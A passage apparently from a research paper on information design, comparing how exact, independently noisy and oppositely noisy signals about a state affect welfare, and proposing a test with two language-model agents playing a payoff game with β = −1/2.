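Rivals' values are closer to the theory because they resemble the case in which each agent has its own state. In the earlier example with two such agents, showing each agent both states more than doubled welfare. An auction is different because a small change in a bid can decide whether a trade happens, so demanding too much can reduce an agent's payoff far more than in a game where actions and payoffs change smoothly.

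None of these experiments gave agents noisy signals with errors designed to offset one another, so none tested the signals that the semidefinite program computes.

The two-agent example could be tested simply by giving two language-model agents the payoff formula with β = −1/2 and varying what they observe about θ. Predicted welfare is 0.44 if both see the exact value, 0.32 if their readings have independent errors and 0.50 if the errors are opposite. Comparing the two noisy schemes would test whether the relationship between the errors matters as the theory predicts. If the agents responded exactly as predicted, and every condition used the same values of θ, a few dozen rounds would be enough to distinguish opposite errors from full disclosure. Real agents would need more rounds. Under opposite errors, the experimenter could also measure how far each agent's load departs from the predicted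 choice of half its reading.
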